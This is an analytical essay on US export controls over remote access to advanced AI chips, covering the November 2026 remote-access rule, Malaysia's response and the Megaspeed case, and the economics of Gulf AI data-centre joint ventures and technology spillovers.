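Guarding a data centre does not stop customers from using its chips remotely. A company in Shanghai can send a program and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip crossing a border. Suppliers therefore also want limits on remote access.

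Those limits work only if the operator carries out know-your-customer checks. Under American export law, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so an operator gains little by not asking about its customers.

A customer's name and address may reveal little about who controls it. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two California companies that buy advanced chips and have links to Chinese parents. One is among Nvidia's preferred partners, and the other changed its name after its parent was blacklisted. Ownership checks therefore have to follow the chain of parent companies to the top.

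Suppliers also want regular reports, because an operator can take on new customers after it passes the initial checks. To meet the security conditions, the operator has to pay for guards and lawyers, tell a foreign government who its customers are, and sometimes turn business away.

### The 2024 scheme for pre-approved data centres

In 2024 the United States tried to do most of the checking once, in advance. *Export license exception expanded*, a note by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its validated end-user programme to data centres in certain countries from 2 October of that year. Once an operator had met strict standards of physical security and cybersecurity, American exporters could ship it specified items under one general authorisation, without a separate licence for each order. The operator did more work at the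 start in return for quicker and more predictable deliveries.

Three months later the Bureau reorganised the scheme as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes a universal approval, which let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres around the world, and a national approval, which let companies from other countries build in specified places. Neither approval covered companies from arms-embargoed countries or data centres built there.

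The government formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The Bureau's summary of the repeal leaves open whether data centres can still apply on the original 2024 terms. The closest current equivalent is the UAE's approved list, which also clears named buyers in advance. But that list was a reward to one country for its help in a war, whereas the 2024 scheme offered approval to operators that met a security standard.

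### Why headquarters count as well as location

Since 17 November 2023, the United States has had a licence requirement for chips based on where the buyer is headquartered, because a Beijing company that owns chips in Malaysia still decides what they compute.

In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved most of this requirement to a different part of the regulations. After the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older headquarters test had also lapsed. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied and that exporters still needed licences for such sales.

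The guidance let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres go on using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they otherwise obeyed the regulations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the Bureau did not define a bona fide operator or give a timetable. An operator with a Chinese parent therefore did not know how long it could keep using its chips.

The test also applied only to the company that received the chips, not to companies that rented time on them. The Bureau had concluded in January 2009 that selling cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Malaysian-owned data centre could therefore rent computing time to a Chinese developer that would have needed a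 licence to buy the same chips.

### The interim final rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so the Bureau may change it after public comment. The Bureau acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written.

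The main new control concerns data centres that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in those places. Officials review applications case by case.

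"Significant" means that the chips involved have a combined total processing performance (aggregate TPP) of more than 12 million units. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as a unit. Operators with more than one site therefore have to work out which sites count together.

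The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts to serve a Chinese company above the limit, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original purchase. American rules normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories also have to investigate their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Country Group D:5 or Macau. This is broader than the headquarters test, since a company headquartered in Singapore may have a Chinese minority shareholder. Finding such a shareholder doesn't in itself trigger the licence requirement.

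The control has one large exemption, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products shown to online shoppers or the posts shown to social media users. The Bureau does not consider these systems a comparable threat. Chinese shopping and social media companies can still rent chips for these systems, so host countries keep some of their Chinese business.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, as long as the required reports are submitted. Stan describes these reports as monthly.

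The rule also removed the worldwide licence requirement that the Bureau had kept but not enforced, so most sales to Germany or Japan no longer formally require a licence. The table shows how the tests combine for a data centre buying advanced chips.

| Location and owner | Customers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, German-owned | European companies | No |
| Germany, German-owned | A Chinese AI developer, above the limit | Yes, reviewed case by case |
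| Malaysia, Malaysian-owned | Malaysian banks | Yes |
| Malaysia, American-owned | Malaysian banks | No, if the reports go in |
| Malaysia, American-owned | A Chinese AI developer, above the limit | Yes, reviewed case by case |
| Malaysia, Chinese-owned | Anyone | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The last two rows show that the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register treats owning chips differently from renting them. Officials refuse by default to let a Chinese company own advanced chips in Malaysia, but they will consider on its merits an application to rent it the same chips in someone else's building. This may make sense, because an independent operator can cut off a customer, while a subsidiary is unlikely to cut off its parent.

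### Deadlines and penalties

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have 30 days' grace, subject to conditions. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, only four weeks before the licence deadline, so an operator can't safely wait to see whether the Bureau relaxes it.

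The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips or downgrade their status in the export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion risk temporary export bans or being added to the Entity List, the American list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

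Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). The legal risk may also extend to past conduct. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. This could alarm an operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion.

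### The threshold in H100 chips

The H100's TPP converts the limit into a number of chips:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units of TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre reaches the limit when it provides Chinese companies with about 758 H100s, or about 300 of the newer B200s. Because the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, the number of chips needed to reach it will fall with each faster generation unless the Bureau raises the limit.

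This allowance is less than half the roughly 1,700 processors that the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer order without a licence, and about one two-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 758 H100s more than ten years, but they could still run a finished model for many users or adapt a smaller one. The limit stops Chinese developers from renting a frontier cluster without a licence but leaves room for ordinary business use.

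### The investment in Malaysia and the Megaspeed affair

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the new rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The pace had been rising, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Much of the building is in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Projects that depend on demand from Chinese companies are the most exposed.

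Singapore has less room for data centres, but companies there order and finance equipment that may end up in other countries. This makes it harder for an exporter to tell from the paperwork where chips will run and for whom.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, became the best-known case of suspected chip diversion. American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. It is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Megaspeed and Nvidia reportedly made $12 billion in deals, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The remote-access rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, having admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive.

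The suspicions about Megaspeed remain unproven. Sending controlled chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but the Bureau had earlier interpreted the export regulations as not covering the rental of computing time, at least if the owner had obtained the chips properly. If Megaspeed only rented out its machines, it may have done openly what the new rule now restricts, and the case would be evidence of a gap in the law more than of smuggling.

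The affair frightened lenders before the rule existed. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers said on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. The rule therefore can't have caused all the damage, although lenders were probably reacting in part to the prospect of new American controls.

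### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

In February 2025, well before the rule, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use certain servers. A minister later said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. By November 2026, Singapore was also working with Malaysia and the United States against smuggling, according to the Malaysian government.

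Malaysia's first reaction to the rule was cooperative. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs and other enforcement agencies to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip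 shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

By 1 December, however, Johari was telling parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the rule because they had no proper records of who was buying the chips. He had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Washington had some grounds for concern, since Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects without a reliable list of the companies importing their most valuable equipment. But the United States was also expecting Malaysia to police buyers it could not identify.

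The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the chip rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had concerns about the restrictions, but said Malaysia also had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry.

It's unclear what Malaysia's refusal can achieve. Chinese and Malaysian buyers will need a licence for the chips whether or not Malaysia agrees to the requirement. Malaysia can still welcome Chinese investors who build with Chinese chips, or decline to help enforce American law against them, though declining would risk the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

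### Whether strict conditions help host countries

Supporters argue that strict conditions make partnerships possible. Officials who can't verify what happens to chips abroad will tend to refuse or delay sales, as the UAE and Saudi Arabia found before 2025. The 2024 scheme followed this reasoning by offering easier shipments to data centres that accepted strict checks. The Gulf agreements give the argument some support, since Qatar and the UAE both accepted American security terms and received their chips.

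That evidence is limited because both countries also offered investment and military support, so security terms alone might not have been enough. Malaysia has attracted a lot of American investment and still ended up on the list of five, which suggests that investment without convincing controls may not be enough either.

Opponents object that the rule punishes compliant hosts for what other companies did. This objection is strongest against the country list. A Malaysian-owned data centre that serves only Malaysian banks and has never had a Chinese customer now needs a licence to buy chips, while an American-owned competitor next door does not. The Malaysian company can't avoid this by behaving well, because the requirement depends on where it is and who owns it. Even if it gets every licence, the wait gives American cloud companies an advantage in Malaysia.

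The Bureau can reasonably reply that it has no quick way to tell honest local operators from the others, and that it uses licence applications to find out. But the same government had approved large sales of AI chips to China itself only months earlier. It is hard to explain to a bank in Kuala Lumpur why Tencent could get approval while the bank's local supplier has to prove that it poses no risk. The chips for China were older and slower, which partly answers the complaint.

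The control on data centres is easier to defend. It depends on whom an operator serves and with how much computing power, and it applies equally in Johor, Frankfurt and Texas-owned buildings abroad. An operator can avoid the licence by limiting its Chinese business. Some will lose money that way because they built for Chinese contracts that were lawful, or seemed to be, at the time, but the rule gives them 90 days and a chance to apply for a licence.

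A fairer arrangement for the five countries would probably look much like the 2024 scheme. A Malaysian or Brazilian operator that accepted inspections, ownership checks and monthly reports could buy chips on the same terms as an American company. The United States would have to share importers' names with the host government, as Johari has asked, and the host would have to keep its own register of who owns the chips. Malaysia and Singapore have until the comment period ends on 19 January to propose this arrangement.

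## Joint ventures in data centres and what the host country gains

A licence allows chips into a country, but someone still has to build the data centre, pay for the chips and electricity, and find customers. How much of the income stays in the host country, where the data centre is located, depends largely on who does each of these. Companies and newspapers call almost any such arrangement a "joint venture", including some in which the partners own nothing together.

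### Who owns the site

In the simplest arrangement, a foreign company owns and runs the data centre, as the big American cloud companies do in many countries. Alternatively, a local company owns the site and rents it to foreign companies. It may provide only the hall, power and cooling while the tenant brings its own chips, or it may buy the chips itself and rent out computing time. A foreign and a local company can also own the site together.

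| | Foreign-owned site | Locally owned site, rented out | Shared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Foreign company buys or leases them locally | Local owner arranges both | Usually the local partner |
| Money | Foreign company | Local owner and its lenders | Both partners |
| Chips | Foreign company | Tenant, or the owner if it sells computing time | The joint company, or the foreign partner |
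| Staff | Foreign engineers, local technicians | Owner runs the building, tenant runs its own software | Both partners send people |
| Control of access | Foreign company | Owner controls the doors, tenant controls its programs | Whatever the contract lays down |
| Income | Foreign company earns from customers; the host gets wages, tax and payment for land and power | Owner earns rent, tenant earns from its customers | Partners divide the profit |

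*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of joint venture in China. An equity joint venture is a separate company whose partners share profits in proportion to the capital they put in. A contractual joint venture need not be a company, and its partners negotiate over profits, votes and staffing.

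American security conditions apply on top of all this, even to a local company that owns every brick and chip.

### The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

The planned UAE–US campus mixes these forms. G42 leads a consortium with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the project the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. OpenAI said in its May 2025 announcement that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, constructs the buildings. Emiratis therefore supply the land, the power connection and the construction, while Americans decide what most of the chips compute.

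On 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings, which will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts of computing capacity, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the whole campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and networks before customers move in. G42 had expected the first 200 megawatts to operate before the end of 2026, so it is close to its schedule. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

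The layout of the rest of the campus is less certain. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, after Iran had named the campus as a target. Yet a month later G42 was still presenting a five-gigawatt campus. The two accounts are compatible if the finished buildings stay where they are and later phases go elsewhere. Dispersal would make the chips safer but slow the links between them, so scattered sites would probably suit running finished models better than frontier training.

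Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft of the chip agreement gave G42 a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest. The same split of the 200 megawatts would give G42 40 megawatts, which is plenty for a country of about ten million people running government services and business software. But G42 does not plan to serve only Emiratis. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

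An export business's profits go to its owners, so they stay in the host country only if the owners live there. If G42 becomes majority American-owned, as it reportedly plans, more than half of any future dividend will leave the UAE. A fair price for the shares would compensate the Emirati sellers for the lost dividends, but it would not make up for the country's loss of control over a company it has treated as its national champion.

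### Microsoft's stake in G42

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, announced in April 2024, bought a minority stake in the company itself rather than in a shared data centre. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The deal gave G42 capital and a famous partner, and gave Microsoft a large customer and a share of future profits.

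Influence in this arrangement runs mostly from Microsoft to G42. Microsoft has a director at G42, while G42 has no say in how Microsoft builds models or where it puts its best engineers. For a host country that hopes to learn from a foreign developer, having the developer invest in its national champion is therefore not equivalent to owning a stake in the developer.

Microsoft also builds its own data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 it published unusually specific figures, which put its spending there from 2023 to the end of 2025 at a little over $7.3 billion. This comprised $1.5 billion for the G42 stake, more than $4.6 billion for data centres, and more than $1.2 billion for local operating expenses and the cost of goods sold. Much of the data-centre money must have gone on imported servers. The local operating part, which includes wages, is about a sixth of the total and the most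 likely to stay in the country.

### Humain's 84 megawatts

Saudi Arabia's Humain owns sites and looks for tenants. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, now holds 51 per cent of the company. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, recently acquired the other 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

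Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia in October 2026 without naming any customers or giving a price. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer. According to EconoTimes, the first phase provides 14 megawatts with about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. The second phase, expected in mid-2027, adds 70 megawatts with roughly 21,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. The American customer's 50 megawatts come from the second phase, and Humain's own cloud service gets the remaining 20.

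The American customer would thus take about 60 per cent of the expansion. If Humain also keeps the whole first phase for its own cloud, 34 megawatts would be left for all other customers, Saudi and foreign. The two Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements, so these shares could change.

The split is similar at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, where Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that (Telecompaper, *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*).

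Some Humain capacity is already running. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* describes a working cluster of Blackwell Ultra chips, meant for Saudi government services, banks, hospitals and energy companies, among others, as a small part of a much larger commitment. Humain and Nvidia have spoken of 500 megawatts over five years, and later of up to 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. Humain has not said whether the 84 megawatts count towards those totals.

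| Project | Planned | Early December 2026 | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus | 5 gigawatts | 200 megawatts built, in commissioning | OpenAI and other American companies, G42 |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | 84 megawatts | A Blackwell Ultra cluster running, possibly part of the first phase | 50 megawatts for an American customer, at least 20 for Humain's cloud |
| Oxagon | 1.5 gigawatts | First 100 megawatts under construction | Up to 50 megawatts for Nebius |

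### Renting out a hall or renting out chips

A local owner's income depends heavily on whether it also buys the chips. One example is Humain's 50 megawatts for the American customer, with assumed prices because the real ones are secret.

Suppose first that Humain rents out only the hall, and that the tenant pays $150 a month for each kilowatt, a plausible rate for a large lease, plus its own electricity:

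50,000 kilowatts × $150 × 12 months = $90 million a year

Now suppose that Humain buys the chips and rents out computing time. At the density of the Vera Rubin phase, 50 megawatts hold about 15,000 chips. If customers use them 90 per cent of the time and pay $3 an hour for each chip, then:

15,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 × $3 ≈ $355 million a year

Humain would have to pay for the chips out of that. It recently borrowed $293 million from the state for about 25 megawatts of chips, or nearly $12 million a megawatt. At that price, chips for 50 megawatts would cost about $587 million, or $117 million a year if they last five years. Electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $22 million a year. Humain would keep roughly $216 million, compared with $90 million for the bare hall, before paying for the building, staff and interest in either case.

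But the rental price of a chip tends to fall once faster chips go on sale. At $1.50 an hour, Humain would keep only about $38 million, less than half of what the empty hall would have earned. If the loan covered only part of the purchase price, Humain would do worse. A low reading of Qatar's agreement implies a cost of $67,000 a chip, including servers and networking, and at that cost Humain would lose money.

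Owning the chips is a bet on the future price of computing. The owner can pass much of that risk to the tenant through a long contract at a fixed price, which is one reason to accept a large American customer even when local firms also want the chips. Without such a contract, a host country short of capital would do better to rent out the data hall and let the tenant supply the chips.

### Tax, jobs and local spending

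When a foreign company owns the site, tax is the host government's main direct claim on its profits. The UAE taxes most corporate profits at 9 per cent, and since 2025 large multinationals have had to pay at least 15 per cent. Even the 15 per cent rate can raise little, because a foreign owner can reduce the profit it declares locally by paying its parent company for chips, software and management. Many governments also offer tax holidays to attract data centres. When the state owns the data centre, as in Saudi Arabia, it can take dividends instead, but it bears any losses.

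Data centres create few permanent jobs. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and that it would employ about 100 full-time once finished. Sites in the Gulf may need more guards and technicians, but they are very unlikely to need ten times as many. Most private-sector workers in the UAE are foreign nationals, who send part of their wages home. A hospital or a car-parts factory would give a government far more jobs per dollar.

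Access to local computing is a better reason to host a data centre. A Saudi hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad can use AI on machines in the kingdom, and users get responses a little faster from a nearby data centre. These benefits depend on how much of the capacity local users can get. Fifty megawatts used to serve an American company's customers do not help the hospital, even if the data centre is next door. A host could write a minimum local share into the lease, with a right to take more as demand grows, since few countries can fill a large data centre in its first year.

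### Electricity and water

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Barakah, the country's only nuclear power station, supplies about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors. The full campus would therefore need roughly the output of a second Barakah, or a great deal of new gas and solar capacity. The 200 megawatts being commissioned equal about 1 per cent of national demand.

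Whether this burden is worthwhile depends on the price of the electricity. Running at five gigawatts all year, the campus would use nearly 44 billion kilowatt-hours. For every cent that the price per kilowatt-hour falls below the cost of supply, the public would subsidise the campus by about $440 million a year. If the tariff covers the full cost, including the new power stations, the host country is in effect exporting electricity, which is an attractive trade for a country with cheap gas and strong sunlight.

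The same reasoning works less well for a host that already has power cuts. A data centre there competes with homes and factories for electricity and usually outbids them. Such a host would need the foreign company to pay for new generating capacity before any chips arrive.

Water probably matters less than electricity for data centres in the Gulf, despite concern about it in dry countries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates for American data centres in 2023 work out at a little under 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, a rate at which a 200-megawatt site would use about 660 million litres a year. The Gulf states get much of their water by desalinating seawater, and modern plants need 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres. Producing the site's water would take well under 1 per cent of the electricity the site itself uses. Inland hosts that draw on rivers or wells don't have that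 option, and for them the source of the water matters more than the annual total.

War adds expense and risk that few planners would have considered in 2025. Hardened, dispersed buildings cost more than one open campus. A site that serves an ally's leading companies can also become a target in that ally's wars, and the host country bears that risk no matter who owns the chips.

### Public money behind Humain

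Saudi Arabia shows how much capital a host country may have to raise when it owns the sites itself. On 8 November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, signed two loan agreements with Humain worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually carry 1 gigawatt.

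The grid costs about $0.4 million per megawatt and the chips nearly $12 million. The grid equipment will also last for decades and could serve a factory or a city if demand for AI fell short, whereas the chips will be out of date within a few years. Nexithon Technologies reads the larger loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips, and that whoever controls the connections will set terms for everyone else. That bet is reasonable for a host but carries a clear risk, because lines sized for 1 gigawatt earn very little while they serve 25 megawatts.

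Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. At the price implied by the chip loan, the chips alone would cost about $35 billion. The Aramco transaction brought in commitments of 9.9 billion riyals, about $2.6 billion. Adding the two loans brings the total to $3.3 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the chips. Tenants that bring their own chips would reduce the amount Humain has to spend, and a signed lease from a large American company would help it borrow. The expansion may therefore depend on the American customer as well as benefit it.

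All this money comes from the Saudi state or companies it controls. If Infra charges Humain less than a bank would, the difference is a subsidy, and part of it may reach the American tenant through lower rent. Saudi Arabia can afford this for a while. A country that had to borrow the same sums abroad would be taking a much larger risk on equipment that ages quickly. It would usually do better to let a foreign company own the chips and charge properly for land and power.

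### Whether joint ventures taught firms in Lithuania and China

Governments often accept low financial returns because they expect their own firms to learn. Economists have tested that expectation outside AI, and the results partly support it.

Beata Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, studied Lithuanian manufacturers from 1996 to 2000 and found that firms produced more from the same inputs when the industries they sold to had more foreign ownership. A rise of one standard deviation in foreign presence in those industries went with a 15 per cent rise in a supplier's output. Javorcik found this effect for ventures with joint foreign and Lithuanian ownership, but found none for wholly foreign-owned ones.

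The likely reason is that a foreign company gains when its suppliers improve but gains nothing from teaching its competitors. It therefore sends engineers to its suppliers and insists on better quality. Ventures with some local ownership also tend to buy more from local firms, so more suppliers learn from them.

China offers a much larger test, because for years it required many foreign investors to take a Chinese partner. Jiang and colleagues combined the government's list of joint ventures with company accounts and patent records for 1998 to 2007. Their data cover 17,875 Chinese firms that became partners in a joint venture and 115,711 that did not.

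A simple comparison of these groups would mislead, since foreigners picked the better firms. Partners had on average about twice as many employees as other firms and nearly three times the sales, and they applied for more patents. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared changes over time, with an equation of this form:

yᵢₜ = α + β₁(PTᵢ × JVᵢₜ) + γXᵢₜ + λᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the productivity or patenting of firm i in year t. PT marks firms that are partners at any time in the period, and JV marks the years after the venture begins. X is a set of other firm characteristics, such as size. The term λ accounts for permanent differences between firms, μ accounts for changes common to all firms in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β₁ is the extra improvement of partners after the venture started, compared with firms that had none. The estimate can still be wrong if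 foreign firms chose partners that were about to improve anyway, and the researchers looked for such trends. In one test, firms with faster-growing productivity were more likely to become partners, but this no longer held when growth was measured more flexibly.

Chinese partners became more productive and innovative after the venture began. Their gains were typically largest when the investors came from the United States, Germany or the United Kingdom. Other Chinese firms in the same industry also gained, as did the ventures' suppliers. Firms that were merely in the same region gained less.

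Competition from a strong new venture hurts local rivals, but the gains in technology typically outweigh the harm, according to NBER's *The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China* (2018), a summary of the first version of the study.

*International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018), as revised in 2019, found that joint ventures passed more technology to other firms in their industry than wholly foreign-owned companies did. This agrees with Javorcik's result for suppliers. The comparison no longer appears in the summary of the article published in 2024, so it deserves less weight than the finding that firms learned from joint ventures. The 2018 version also found almost no benefit to outside firms in broad sectors where China prohibited joint ventures in some activities. Governments and investors tend to guard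 the most sensitive technology in such sectors.

### The Chinese car industry

A study of one industry can show more precisely what firms learned. China let foreign carmakers into its market in exchange for technology, requiring them to form joint ventures with Chinese carmakers. The Chinese partners also made cars under their own brands, so anything they learned from the ventures should show up in those cars.

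In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) compared cars made by joint ventures with the Chinese partners' own cars on many aspects of quality. If a foreign company makes excellent engines but ordinary interiors, and its Chinese partner's own cars then improve mainly in their engines, the partner has probably learned from the venture, because a general improvement in Chinese cars would have raised the other aspects too. The partners' cars did come to share the particular strengths of their joint ventures' cars. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers who served both companies appear to have passed on much of the knowledge.

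But the effect was modest. Ownership ties accounted for 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the partners' own models between 2001 and 2014, relative to models from Chinese firms without such ties. An earlier version of the study, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), estimated that, compared with unrestricted foreign investment, the policy had raised the quality of those models by 3.8 to 12.7 per cent and their sales by 0.9 to 3.9 per cent between 2007 and 2014.

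These figures are compatible with the broader Chinese results, because the 8.3 per cent measures only the advantage of having a foreign partner over not having one. A Chinese carmaker without a partner could still hire a joint venture's engineers or buy from its suppliers. This suggests that the movement of skilled people and the growth of local suppliers can spread knowledge in a host country even where no local company holds shares.

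### How much of this carries over to AI data centres

Chinese carmakers learned from joint ventures that designed and built cars. Volkswagen gave its own design technology to one of its ventures. The American networking company 3Com let a joint venture with Huawei use its licences in 2003, and Symantec later agreed to contribute its security software to another. In each case the foreign partner gave the venture the knowledge that made its product valuable.

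In an AI data centre, the foreign partner usually keeps its knowledge of chip design and model training elsewhere. Nvidia sells finished chips but keeps the designs. The tenant's researchers may work in San Francisco and send their programs to Abu Dhabi over the network. They choose the data, design the model, decide what to do when training goes wrong, and move the parameters out of the host country. The host's technicians replace failed machines and keep the temperature down, which they can do without ever seeing the model.

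The security conditions widen this separation, because limits on who may enter the building or log in also keep out the local engineers who might have learned most. Jiang and colleagues note that Huawei's venture with Symantec ended in 2012 largely because Symantec feared the connection would damage its standing with the American government. An American developer in the Gulf has similar reasons for caution, and today's export controls strengthen them.

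Most host countries also lack China's bargaining power. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Study Shows Big Benefits to Chinese Companies From Joint Ventures* quotes Wolfgang Keller, one of the researchers, as saying that access to the Chinese market was worth more than access to a smaller one. Foreign companies seem to have accepted local partners partly because they had to. Equity and contractual joint ventures made up 63 per cent of foreign direct investment in China in 1997. China dropped many of its joint-venture requirements when it joined the World Trade Organization, and by 2012 the share had fallen to about 22 per cent, while that of wholly foreign-owned companies had risen from 36 to 77 per cent. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can offer electricity and capital, but an American AI company could do without access to their home markets.

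Local suppliers can learn to build power systems and cooling for dense racks of chips, as the Lithuanian firms in Javorcik's study learned from demanding customers. Khazna will have built 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi by the time it delivers its Ajman data centre, and it can sell that experience to other countries. But the chips and servers come from abroad, so it is mainly builders and electrical firms that learn from these projects.

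Predictable rules may also help technology spread. Jiang and colleagues found that joint ventures spread more technology within their industries after China joined the World Trade Organization, when investors had less reason to fear that officials would change the terms or let others take their designs. A Gulf host with clear property rights and a trusted security record might see a similar effect. In AI, though, both the investor and the American government have to be willing to share the technology.

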